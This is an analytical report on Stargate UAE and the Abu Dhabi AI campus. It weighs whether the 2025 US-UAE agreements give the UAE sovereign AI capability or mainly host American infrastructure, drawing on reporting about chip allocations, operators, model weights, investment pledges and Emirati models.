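# Stargate UAE and the Abu Dhabi AI campus: capability transfer or hosted infrastructure?

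## The 2025 agreements: who builds, operates, supplies and pays

Stargate UAE is a cluster of AI data centres under construction in Abu Dhabi, the capital of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). It is planned to draw 1 gigawatt (GW) of electrical power, about what a large nuclear reactor produces. The cluster is the first part of the UAE-US AI Campus, a 5 GW group of data centres that the two governments announced in May 2025. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, is building the cluster. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, and Oracle, an American company that sells cloud computing, are to operate the cluster.

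The parties describe this bargain in different terms. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* presents it as part of an effort to help governments "build sovereign AI capability". In the partners' joint release, SoftBank's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (2025), Oracle's chairman Larry Ellison called the project "a new standard for digital sovereignty". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025) describes the aim as "extending the American tech stack to an important strategic partner". In Axios' *OpenAI, UAE to build massive AI center in Abu Dhabi* (2025), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, spoke of leading countries "onto the U.S. rails".

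These descriptions are compatible, because a country can gain from joining another country's system. But they leave open whether the UAE is acquiring AI capability that it could use on its own terms, or mainly supplying land, power and money for American systems. Other governments have reason to care about the answer. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a Georgetown University analysis, suggests that the UAE partnership and a similar one with Saudi Arabia could become prototypes for later American agreements.

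### The campus and the cluster

The two governments announced the campus first, on 15 May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi. It is to have 5 GW of data centre capacity and a science park on a site of 10 square miles. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 will build the campus and operate it with several American companies, using nuclear, solar and gas power. The compute, meaning the processing power of the AI chips, is mainly for American hyperscalers, companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle that run very large cloud data centres. "Approved cloud service providers" can also use it. From Abu Dhabi, the hyperscalers could serve nearly half of the world's population, who live within 2,000 miles. By September 2026 the UAE was revising the campus plan because of the Iran war, according to a Reuters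 report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

On 22 May 2025 six companies announced Stargate UAE. According to the joint release that SoftBank published, G42 builds the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle operate it. Nvidia supplies the chips in its Blackwell-generation GB300 systems, and Cisco provides networking and security. SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, is listed as a partner without a stated task. The first 200 MW were due in 2026, and Gulf Today (2025) expected that phase to hold about 100,000 Nvidia chips. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Commits to Giant U.A.E. Data Center in Global Expansion* (Brown, 2025) reported that the partners had not finalised the other 800 MW.

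The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* gives 500 MW for 2026, but that figure is for the whole campus, so it does not necessarily contradict the 200 MW planned for Stargate UAE.

*AI Arrives In The Middle East* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kourabi, 2025), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, described G42 as by far the most dominant player in the UAE's data centre market. Before the May 2025 deal, G42's subsidiary Khazna ran large sites in Abu Dhabi and Dubai, and its cloud business, Core42, operated AI chips in several countries. Microsoft had invested $1.5 billion in G42 and held a seat on its board. Khazna is also the developer of Stargate UAE, according to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025). The UAE therefore already had companies able to build and run data centres, and the deal deserves credit only for what it adds to them.

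### What the partners left unstated

A data centre of this kind usually involves several contracts. A developer constructs the buildings and connects the power. Somebody buys the chips, which tend to cost more than everything else together. An operator runs the machines, and a tenant pays for the computing. One company can fill more than one of these roles, and the May 2025 announcements assign only some of them.

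Brown reported that G42 pays for constructing the buildings, but neither G42 nor OpenAI disclosed a cost. A Bloomberg report, published in The Star as *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy*, describes OpenAI as an "anchor tenant" of the campus. The joint release names Nvidia as the chip supplier but does not name the buyer. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in the research institute's directory of data centres, lists the owner as "G42 (likely)" and the user as OpenAI. Epoch AI infers the ownership from company statements and reports about export agreements, and adds that Oracle might acquire some of the chips.

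Cost estimates do not settle the point either. Epoch AI puts the capital cost, including chips, at $7.6 billion for the first 200 MW and $37.9 billion for the full gigawatt. A source told Axios in May 2025 that G42 might spend $8 to $10 billion in the Gulf and a similar amount in the United States. The Gulf spending would roughly cover either the first 200 MW with chips or a much larger set of buildings without them.

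Oracle agreed to lease the American Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, for 15 years and sub-leases it to OpenAI, according to the technology writer M.G. Siegler. The partners have published no such terms for Abu Dhabi. Outsiders do not know how long OpenAI is bound to stay, who may end the arrangement, whether Emirati users have a claim on part of the computing, or who keeps the chips when the lease runs out. The six companies signed a memorandum of understanding in May 2025, according to a Cisco announcement in IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE*. Such memoranda normally record intentions and leave the binding terms to later contracts.

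### OpenAI for Countries and "ChatGPT nationwide"

Stargate UAE was the first partnership under OpenAI for Countries, a programme that OpenAI (2025) had launched two weeks earlier. The company offered governments help building data centres in their own countries, a version of ChatGPT adapted to the local language and culture, continued work on security, and a jointly financed national start-up fund. In return, partner countries would invest in the wider Stargate project. OpenAI wanted ten partnerships in the first phase. It has since added programmes for health, cybersecurity and disaster relief, among others, under the former British finance minister George Osborne.

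OpenAI's offer is narrower than the phrase "sovereign AI capability" suggests. Nothing on OpenAI's list transfers model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model and allow whoever holds them to run it without its developer. In a later statement on localisation, OpenAI argued that only a few countries can develop frontier models, and that the task for most is to adapt the best existing ones. On this view, a country is sovereign when its data stay at home and the model complies with its laws and works in its language, while OpenAI keeps the model. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, described this division of labour as "We'll provide the engine" on a panel that Fortune (2025) covered.

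OpenAI also promised that the UAE would be the first country to "enable ChatGPT nationwide", which some news outlets interpreted as a gift to every resident. Axios reported that the UAE would secure ChatGPT Plus, the paid tier at $20 a month, for the entire population. Brown attributed to OpenAI a promise of an enhanced version, free across the country. When the Dubai newspaper Khaleej Times traced the story, it found only OpenAI's sentence about nationwide access, which mentions neither Plus nor a price. Emirates 24/7's *No Free ChatGPT Plus Subscriptions in the UAE* (2025) then reported, six days after the announcement, that the agreement included no free individual subscriptions. The promise changed little for residents, who could already use both the free and the paid versions.

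OpenAI's later steps in the UAE went through institutions. In January 2026 it started an education programme, with the UAE among the first countries to take part (OpenAI, 2026). In February Semafor's *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* described plans for a model fluent in the local Arabic dialect, possibly with content restrictions. One person who had worked on it said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. OpenAI would keep offering its global version alongside it. In November 2026, after Abu Dhabi's crown prince met OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, the emirate and the company reached four agreements, on government services, energy, investment and education (The National, *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education*, 2026). Alongside them, Abu Dhabi began a pilot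 on food imports in which AI helps with regulatory checks and officials keep the final decision (Free Press Journal, *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government*, 2026).

### The reciprocal investment

In March 2025, two months before the campus announcement, the UAE also committed to a 10-year, $1.4 trillion investment framework in the United States. That averages $140 billion a year, four times the UAE's total stock of direct investment in the US in 2023, which the White House put at $35 billion. Semafor noted that the framework covers procurement as well as investment, so purchases of American goods can count towards it.

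Only a small part of the $1.4 trillion pledge was tied to specific projects. The White House's *Thanks to President Trump, UAE Announces Significant Investments in U.S. Economy* (2025) names a partnership that hopes to raise up to $100 billion for data centres and energy. Its members include BlackRock, Microsoft and MGX, Abu Dhabi's state-owned AI investment company. The document also lists a $25 billion energy and data centre initiative, a $1.2 billion mining partnership, a stake in Texan gas exports and an aluminium smelter. The stated sums total about $126 billion, or 9% of the pledge, and part of that is other investors' money. Holland and Maccioni of Reuters pointed out in *UAE commits to $1.4 trillion US investment, White House says* that some of the items had already been announced.

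In the May agreement, the UAE also undertook to match investment in the UAE with investment in American data centres, but public accounts differ on what it must match. The White House said the UAE will "invest in, build, or finance" US data centres "at least as large and as powerful" as those in the UAE. Axios described a dollar invested in the US for every dollar the UAE puts into the Abu Dhabi project, while the Bloomberg report in The Star described a dollar of investment for every dollar of chips received.

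If American hyperscalers equip most of the campus at their own expense, matching Emirati spending on it would require only a modest investment, while matching its capacity would require more with every building. At Epoch AI's cost per gigawatt, matching the capacity of a finished 5 GW campus would cost about $190 billion.

MGX became a founding owner of the American Stargate venture, with OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle, in January 2025, before either the $1.4 trillion pledge or the campus, though its share is often cited as part of this exchange. OpenAI and SoftBank hold 40% each, which leaves at most a fifth for Oracle and MGX together, and press reports at the time put MGX's contribution at about $7 billion. In 2025 the Stargate company had not itself invested in the Abilene site, according to the account that Siegler reproduced, so a contribution to the venture did not necessarily pay for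 a data centre. The May agreement called for further Emirati money for Stargate in the US but did not specify an amount.

Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who heads the sovereign fund Mubadala, said in a June 2026 statement on the UAE Embassy site that "we are exceeding commitments we made to the US one year ago". Outsiders cannot check such a claim without a breakdown of the pledge into specific projects, and Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that the UAE had not given one. Semafor reported that the US-UAE Business Council counted more than $100 billion of investment and trade deals in the year after Trump's visit. That total measures announcements rather than spending, and payment can follow years later or not at all.

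Individual transactions are firmer evidence. Kruppa and Gardizy's *UAE Fund MGX Quietly Becomes One of the Biggest Data Center Financiers* reported that MGX was to become the largest shareholder of Aligned Data Centers, one of the biggest American operators, after a $40 billion sale to an investor group, and that it had bought a minority stake in another operator, Vantage. The U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *Delivering on Promises* lists a $1.375 billion funding round for the data centre start-up Crusoe, co-led by a Mubadala subsidiary. These deals show Emirati capital going into American AI infrastructure, but not how much the UAE has paid, because the $40 billion is the price for the whole group of buyers. Buying an existing operator also changes who owns its data centres but does not in itself add any.

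### What "capability" consists of

AI capability has several parts, and a country can have some without the others. It may own a building full of chips but depend on a foreign company to run them, or train its own model on rented machines. The sums and the word "sovereign" therefore can't show whether the UAE is gaining capability. The table divides capability into seven layers and shows what the 2025 announcements established for each.

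| Layer | What it would mean for the UAE to have it | Position in the 2025 announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Land and power | Sites and a reliable electricity supply at gigawatt scale | The UAE provides both |
| Buildings | Companies that can finance and construct data centres | G42 builds and pays |
| Chips | Ownership of the processors and a say over who uses them | No stated owner; Epoch AI infers G42 |
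| Operation | Running, securing and repairing the cluster | OpenAI and Oracle |
| Models and weights | Models that Emirati institutions can run and change without the developer's consent | Access to OpenAI's models, with no transfer of weights |
| Skilled people | Engineers and researchers who can do this work and remain in the country | A science park and talent development, without numbers |
| Legal permission | Lasting American consent to receive the chips and keep using them | Dependent on US export rules and security conditions |

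The last layer affects most of the others. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, licenses exports of advanced chips, and since July 2026 its rules have allowed approved entities in the UAE to receive them without a licence. Emirati ownership was part of the plan from the start. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (2025) describes "approved UAE organizations" that would acquire American technology themselves, subject to regular audits and oversight by both governments. If Washington withdrew its permission, G42 would still own its buildings, and perhaps the processors inside them, but it could not lawfully obtain new processors.

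## The case that the UAE hosts American infrastructure

When the U.S. Department of Commerce announced the campus, it described the computing there as "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". Taken literally, this means American companies have first claim on the capacity, and an Emirati ministry or start-up would normally use it as their customer.

The phrase "approved cloud service providers" could cover an Emirati company such as Core42. But the phrase appears in a sentence about know-your-customer checks, which cloud companies use to find out who is renting their machines. The two governments committed to strengthening those checks together. An Emirati provider would therefore probably need American agreement to use capacity in the UAE, while an American hyperscaler qualifies by its nationality.

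OpenAI and Oracle's role as operators also supports this view, because whoever runs a cluster schedules its work and can cut a customer off. When the US issued the first export licences in October 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that only data centres managed by approved American operators could run the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*.

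On the published terms, OpenAI also keeps the model weights and promises the UAE the use of its tools in government, energy, healthcare, education and transport. In *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a Stanford survey of what American companies sell under this label, Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI offers governments access rather than ownership, and that governments can neither inspect nor modify the underlying systems. To serve ChatGPT from Abu Dhabi, OpenAI would have to load a copy of the weights onto machines there, but it would stay under the operators' control.

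The closest thing to an exception is the version of ChatGPT for the UAE government. Semafor reported that OpenAI makes it by further training an existing model. The UAE can therefore influence the answers without holding the model. OpenAI has also released models whose weights anyone can download, but the UAE did not need a data centre agreement to get those.

### Who gets the chips

Two days before the campus announcement, *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein, 2025) described a draft deal that would let the UAE import 500,000 of the most advanced chips each year until 2027. One-fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies building data centres in the country. Freifeld's Reuters report, *US close to letting UAE import millions of Nvidia AI chips*, gave the same split and added that the deal might run until 2030.

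The split works out as follows:

| | Share | Chips a year | Chips over 2025–2027 | Data centre capacity filled each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | 20% | 100,000 | 300,000 | about 200 MW |
| American operators | 80% | 400,000 | 1,200,000 | about 800 MW |
| Total | 100% | 500,000 | 1,500,000 | about 1 GW |

The last column uses Mohammed Soliman's estimate of roughly 500,000 chips per gigawatt. Soliman is a senior fellow at the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank.

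Only the reservation for American companies is official. The 500,000-chip figure and the one-fifth share come from people who spoke anonymously about a draft, and both describe a maximum rather than deliveries. The Commerce Department authorised far fewer chips in November 2025, when it allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy up to 35,000 GB300s. Some later accounts, including Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026), assign all 500,000 chips to G42, which contradicts the Bloomberg and Reuters reports.

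Even a fifth of the total would be a lot of computing. Bloomberg's sources expected G42 to be able to buy the equivalent of 1 to 1.5 million H100s, an earlier Nvidia chip, over the life of the deal. That is about four times what the Biden administration's rules would have let it buy.

But G42's share of the chips may overstate how much computing Emiratis get to use. G42's first-year allocation of 100,000 chips would roughly fill the first phase of Stargate UAE, where OpenAI is the expected user. If G42 installs them there, its fifth of the chips will also serve an American company.

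### The American argument for tying the Gulf in

Many American officials and analysts consider this arrangement a success. After meeting Sheikh Tahnoon in May 2025, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, argued that China was catching up fast and that the country that "builds its partner ecosystem the fastest" would win.

Soliman argues in his January 2026 memo for the Middle East Institute that the country with the most computing will lead in AI, so the United States has to add capacity abroad as well as at home, and that the Gulf is the main place where it can do so. He writes that if American companies expand there under American security rules, they can serve customers in Asia and Africa, and the region "remains anchored to the American technology stack" of chips, cloud services and models that work together. Other countries could then copy the arrangement and choose American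 technology over Chinese. He has also described the aim as getting the Gulf "on Team America AI", in Supply Chain Digital's *Why the Middle East is Betting on AI in Supply Chains*.

*If Compute is the New Oil*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that spreading American models deepens partnerships "while creating dependence on U.S. technology instead of China's". It also treats China as a viable alternative supplier for the UAE and Saudi Arabia, which is why their choice matters to Washington.

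The deal's effect on the UAE's ties with China is less certain. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American chips, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, and G42 had already removed Huawei equipment from its data centres. But according to Phenomenal World, G42's stake in TikTok's owner ByteDance passed to Lunate, another of Sheikh Tahnoon's investment vehicles, and the UAE went on working with China on 5G networks, drones and military technology. So the American condition has changed what G42 buys more than the country's foreign relations.

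### The argument against dependence

Meinhardt and colleagues argue that a government building its services on OpenAI's models can't take the models elsewhere, because it doesn't have them. OpenAI runs its country programme in coordination with the US government, so continued access may come to depend on good relations with Washington. Switching to a rival would not remove that risk, since the strongest rivals are American too. The customer remains exposed to commercial contracts, US export controls and American laws on access to data. Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that programmes like this often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate, dependence", though they also see real gains, such as keeping public records in the country.

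*The Gulf sovereignty paradox*, a 2026 analysis of the region's AI strategies, applies the argument to G42. The company obtained Nvidia chips and OpenAI's models only after accepting conditions on its Chinese partnerships, so it needed American permission to build "ostensibly sovereign infrastructure". The analysis also warns that under the US CLOUD Act, American authorities can demand data that American companies hold, even if the servers are in Abu Dhabi. If an American operator keeps the logs, that data would include the questions a ministry or national oil company puts to an AI system, which can reveal its production forecasts or which emergencies it is preparing for.

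Washington could also exert power by refusing to license the next generation of chips, which would leave the existing machines running but falling behind. *Meeting the compute imperative in the Gulf countries*, from Strategy&, a consultancy in the PwC group, notes that every new generation of chips renews the dependence on foreign supply.

Colin Powers, who wrote the Phenomenal World essay, sees the AI deals, including the campus, as a continuation of an older bargain. The Gulf monarchies priced their oil in dollars and invested the proceeds in American markets, and later in Silicon Valley. In exchange they expected Washington to protect their rule. The investments brought them little technology, and Powers thinks the Iran war showed how limited the protection is. He accepts that hosting the infrastructure could give the Gulf more than its earlier investments did. But it also exposes the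 region to the financial risks of its American partners, including Oracle, which has borrowed billions to build data centres for OpenAI.

Only some definitions of "compute sovereignty" support the critics. Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu, in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, divide it into three levels: how much AI computing is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the chip vendors. Stargate UAE is on Emirati territory and G42 is likely to own it, so only the chips are clearly foreign. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) defines sovereignty as operational control, meaning the ability to observe a system, make decisions about it and act on them. By that standard the UAE has much less sovereignty, because OpenAI and Oracle operate the cluster. The second definition seems better suited to this report's question, because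 an owner who can't decide what the machines do has made an investment without gaining a capability.

The threat of withdrawal by Washington is so far mostly hypothetical for the UAE, and in July 2026 the US relaxed its export rules in the country's favour. But events outside the UAE's control can change the terms. Hancock (2026) reported in *Does the Nvidia turmoil spell trouble for the Gulf's AI ambitions?* that American lawmakers renewed their push for several bills on chip controls after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, left in November 2026. Soliman told Hancock that the Gulf deals were safe because they rest on agreements between governments, but that protection lasts only as long as the governments continue to agree.

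### What a landlord can demand

The best reply to this case is that the American side also depends on the UAE. In *The Landlord Question*, an analysis for the Arab Gulf States Institute, Marks compares a country that hosts AI data centres with a landlord. Changing data centres is harder than changing oil suppliers, because the tenant's data, model weights and customer connections are on the landlord's property and are expensive to move. The host collects rent, builds up industries such as construction and cooling, and may later move into more advanced work. In *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East*, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) warned that the United States, having escaped its dependence on the region's oil, should not come to depend on the region for AI.

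Whether the UAE has this power depends first on how much of its tenants' computing it hosts. OpenAI has contracted 10 GW in the United States, including 3 GW within 90 days, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*. The first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi would add 2% to that, and the full gigawatt 10%. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, already runs at about 0.6 GW, three times the first phase planned for Abu Dhabi. Losing 200 MW would be a nuisance for OpenAI, and losing a gigawatt would hurt it, at least until it found a replacement. A finished 5 GW campus would matter more to the American industry as a whole, but several companies would share it, and each could judge its own exposure.

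How easily a tenant can leave depends on the work it does there. Marks writes that training needs large numbers of current chips for long periods and ties a customer to a site, while inference, the running of finished models for users, is "migratory and price sensitive". The leading American developers have committed most of their training through 2027 to other suppliers, so the Gulf is most likely to get inference, which is the easiest work to move elsewhere. Marks is writing mainly about Saudi Arabia, but the same developers are the UAE's potential tenants. Model weights tie OpenAI to a site less than the landlord comparison suggests, since it keeps copies elsewhere and can load them onto any suitable cluster.

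OpenAI has already turned down an expansion in Texas, paused a British project over energy costs and dropped a site in Norway. Leaving a running cluster would be harder than dropping a plan, and how hard depends partly on who owns the chips. If G42 bought them, OpenAI has less money tied up in Abu Dhabi, and G42 would have to find another approved user if OpenAI left. If OpenAI or Oracle bought them, leaving would mean moving or writing off billions of dollars of equipment. The UAE would then have more leverage over its tenants, even though it owned less of the cluster.

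War has made the site less attractive. Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times. Stargate UAE is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has also been attacked. The UAE plans air defences and wants to spread the later phases across several sites. Even so, a cautious tenant would use the site only for work it could also run elsewhere.

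The UAE's position is stronger where the customers are local. Strategy& notes that data rules require much of the demand from Gulf governments and regulated industries to be met inside the region. A company that wants this business therefore can't serve it from data centers in Virginia. This gives the UAE influence over access to its own market, but that market may be too small to fill gigawatts of capacity.

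Money is another source of influence. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) says regional funds were reportedly discussing joining a $20 to $30 billion financing round, and MGX already owned OpenAI shares. But the funds could use this influence without hosting any servers, and it is greatest before they have paid. Competition also weakens it, because the UAE and Saudi Arabia are building in parallel instead of bargaining together, according to *The Gulf sovereignty paradox*. An American company that dislikes one country's terms can therefore try the other.

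These are all ways to influence companies, but the US government decides whether the chips can be exported to the UAE. The UAE can use them to influence Washington only if its tenants lobby on its behalf. There is some precedent for such lobbying. Technology executives pressed the Trump administration to scrap the Biden-era chip limits, as Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein reported, and it did so in May 2025. But those companies wanted to sell more chips and build more data centres, which also suited the UAE. They would have less reason to help the UAE in a dispute over, for example, who may use the machines or whether an Emirati company should replace an American operator.

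## The case that the UAE is gaining AI capability

Besides influence over its tenants, a country that hosts a data centre may gain companies that can build the next one, chips of its own, foreign customers and domestically developed models. The UAE has some of each, though several predate the 2025 deal.

### Building and running large sites

In January 2026, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said that more than 7,000 construction workers and over 100 cranes were working on the campus around the clock (Reddy, 2026, *UAE a global leader in artificial intelligence, says G42 CEO*). After the first 200 MW, Xiao planned to add 200 to 500 MW every quarter. At that pace, the rest of the 5 GW would take about two and a half to six years.

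Few companies have built at that speed. A developer that does learns to order electrical equipment years ahead, cool dense racks of chips in desert heat, and open one part of a site while building the next. This knowledge stays useful whoever rents the buildings, and G42 can sell it abroad. The company already has a project in Kenya, which Xiao said was progressing despite local difficulties.

Running the machines is a separate skill. OpenAI and Oracle operate Stargate UAE, so G42's engineers will learn from it only what the operators let them see. They can learn more on the chips that G42 runs itself through Core42. Xiao said G42 had licences for chips from Nvidia, AMD and Cerebras, a Californian company that G42 backed as a start-up. Having three suppliers protects G42 against one company's prices or shortages, but all three are American.

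### Models made in Abu Dhabi

Abu Dhabi has two main AI model developers. The Technology Innovation Institute, a state research body, makes the Falcon models. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) makes the K2 models through its Institute of Foundation Models, which has offices in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris.

The newest large release is K2 Horizon, a family of six models that the university's institute published on 3 September 2026. The models range from 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters (individual weights), and their licence lets anyone use and change them, according to *K2 Horizon* (Cornelißen, 2026). The largest uses only 23 billion of its parameters at a time, so it takes less computing power to run than its size suggests.

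Cornelißen noted that the promised training data were still missing at launch. In November, *K2-Horizon* (Xing, 2026) described a release that included the data, training code, logs and intermediate versions of the models. Four of the models share a training set of 22 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The project's own software produced roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic training text. A team that can publish all this has mastered the whole process of making a model. That is an advance on the 2025 model K2 Think, which *A Small LLM K2 Think from the UAE Challenges Global Giants* (Bordoloi, 2025) compared with Western rivals. K2 Think's makers started from Qwen, a model by the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained it further.

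The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave the largest K2 Horizon model 47 points on its Intelligence Index, 30 more than its predecessor, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026). In November the firm listed Meta's Muse Wonder at 44 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65. If the index did not change in between, the UAE has a model about as good as one of Meta's best and far behind the leader. The strongest models with downloadable weights are Chinese. Xing claims only that K2 Horizon leads or is competitive with strong open models of its size on coding and agent tests.

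Other Emirati models have narrower purposes. In October 2026 the Technology Innovation Institute launched three models, Al Bayan reported. One, Falcon-Emirati, has 7 billion parameters and specialises in the Emirati dialect and its idioms, according to Aletihad. A week later MBZUAI and Inception42, G42's applied AI company, released Jais 3, which handles spoken and written Arabic in several dialects and can transcribe conversations or prepare documents, Aletihad reported. OpenAI has been working on a version of ChatGPT in the local dialect, and the Emirati models would give the UAE a fallback in this area that it controls.

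Emirati institutions have often trained these models on American hardware, some of it outside the UAE. The Technology Innovation Institute trained its large 2023 Falcon models on Nvidia chips rented from Amazon's cloud. According to a 2023 Reuters report, the first Jais model was trained on a supercomputer in California that Cerebras built with G42 and that G42 called the world's largest for AI training.

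Stargate UAE cannot have trained K2 Horizon, because its first 200 MW had yet to open in late October, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). K2 Horizon is the best evidence of Emirati skill, but it therefore provides little evidence about the benefits of hosting. The campus could still help Emirati researchers train later models if they get a share of its computing power.

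### The plan to export AI services

In October 2026 Xiao said the UAE had an opportunity to become an exporter of intelligence rather than energy (Abigael, 2026, *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence*). Customers abroad would send requests to a model in the UAE and pay for the tokens. Xiao expects the cost of intelligence to end up equal to the cost of energy, according to Al Bayan. If so, a country with cheap electricity would have an advantage in selling AI.

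Distance is a small obstacle. Xiao estimates that data centres in the UAE can reach Singapore in under 50 milliseconds, more than half of Europe in under 60 and nearly half of Africa in under 100. A person waiting for a chatbot's answer would hardly notice these delays.

G42 wants a computing centre that can produce up to 100 trillion tokens a day, according to *Abu Dhabi's G42 to build 'agent factory' to manage self-running AI systems* (Essaid, 2026). That would be 25,000 tokens a day, or about 19,000 English words, for each of the four billion people Xiao says Abu Dhabi can serve. G42 also offers other governments a "digital embassy", in which a country without enough power or chips uses computing in the UAE but keeps authority over its data and rules. Microsoft is a partner in both projects.

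There is much less evidence of demand. EconoTimes pointed out that G42's campus announcement includes no export revenue forecast and lists no overseas customers, and that the four billion are people within reach of the network, not users. Xiao himself has called commercialisation and near-term returns the challenge in Africa.

How much the UAE would gain from exports also depends on whose model the service uses. If a hospital in Nairobi pays OpenAI for a service that runs in Abu Dhabi, OpenAI sets the price and keeps the customer, while the UAE earns rent and sells electricity. If the hospital pays Core42 for a service built on K2 Horizon, an Emirati company has the customer and can improve the product. Only the second sale would build much capability, and the UAE already has K2 Horizon to offer.

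### The November 2026 agreements with OpenAI

OpenAI signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi on 2 November 2026. Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026) carries the state news agency's account of them, and an interview with Inception42's chief executive on CNN Business Arabic (2026) adds some detail on the company's role.

| Signatories | What the agreement covers | What the Emirati side contributes |
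|---|---|---|
| ADNOC (the state oil company), G42 through Inception42, OpenAI | OpenAI's models across ADNOC's operations, including investment and commercial decisions | Inception42 connects the models to ADNOC's data and operations |
| Abu Dhabi government, OpenAI | Putting a set of regulations into machine-readable form, so that AI can help check applications for permits and certificates | A government department leads the project |
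| Mubadala, Inception42, OpenAI | Investment analysis, the search for opportunities and risk assessment | No separate tasks announced |
| Inception42, OpenAI | Five years of joint work to bring AI into government, large organisations and education | Inception42 supplies applied AI work and consulting |

None of the four deals, as announced, gives an Emirati institution model weights or a part in training OpenAI's models. For ADNOC and the food-import pilot, the models run on chips inside the UAE. The pilot uses OpenAI's own local inference service (Stanciuc, 2026, *Altman signs four Abu Dhabi deals, from permits to Mubadala investments*).

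Two of the agreements could nevertheless give the Emirati side more than access to a model. Inception42's engineers will learn which of ADNOC's records a model needs, where it makes mistakes and how to fit it into existing work. Much of that knowledge would apply to another company's model. The government project turns regulations into a form that AI systems can apply, with each assessment traceable to a particular rule. Another capable model could probably use the converted rules if the government owns them, but it is unclear from the announcement whether it does.

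But G42 had already announced a partnership in 2023 to use OpenAI's models in finance, energy, healthcare and public services, according to Reuters. Three years later, the two companies are again introducing OpenAI's models into some of the same sectors. The first partnership may have taught G42 to apply AI, but it did not end G42's reliance on OpenAI.

Abu Dhabi has also bought from its own companies. In February 2026 the Department of Government Enablement (2026) announced that it would develop and deploy AI with Inception, a G42 company, beginning with software for procurement and personnel. For training, the Department of Government Enablement (2025) used American firms, setting up courses in cybersecurity and data management with Amazon's cloud business and Oracle. These courses help officials run systems safely but do not teach them to build a frontier model.

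G42 is also seeking partners outside Stargate. In October 2026, it signed memoranda of understanding with AMI Labs, AI researcher Yann LeCun's company, according to TradeArabia's *G42 and Yann LeCun's AMI Labs sign MoUs* (2026). If the memoranda lead to actual work, G42 would have a second source of research and depend less on OpenAI.

### American critics who fear the same outcome

Emirati officials and OpenAI present the partnership as a route to sovereign capability. Some American security critics oppose the deal because they too think the UAE will gain something valuable. Their suspicion of G42 predates the campus. G42 had used Huawei equipment and worked with the Chinese genomics company BGI on Covid testing. In November 2023, The New York Times reported that American intelligence agencies feared G42 could pass American technology to China. When asked about the story at a conference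 in Abu Dhabi, Xiao said he had not finished reading it (Gordon, 2023, *The UAE's leading AI CEO addresses bombshell New York Times report*).

In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, then the Republican chairman of the House select committee on China, asked the Commerce Department to consider export restrictions on G42 over its alleged links to China, which the company denied. That spring Microsoft invested in G42, a deal that AI Magazine's *Top 100 Leaders 2026* (2026) connects with G42's break from Chinese hardware suppliers. When news of the Gulf chip deals broke in May 2025, Gallagher's successor, John Moolenaar, still pointed to the committee's concerns about G42 and called for safeguards before any more agreements.

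The critics have several dangers in mind, and they don't all imply that the UAE gains capability:

- **Chip diversion.** Someone ships the processors on to China. China gains computing, and the UAE loses it.
- **Remote access.** A Chinese company rents time on machines in Abu Dhabi, perhaps through a front company, and the chips never move. The UAE earns a fee but learns little.
- **Theft of model weights.** Someone copies a frontier model from the servers. If Emirati agencies did so, they could run it without OpenAI, and that would be a large gain in capability.
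- **Frontier computing under an autocracy.** The Emirati state gains influence over machines that American companies need, or uses AI for surveillance at home.

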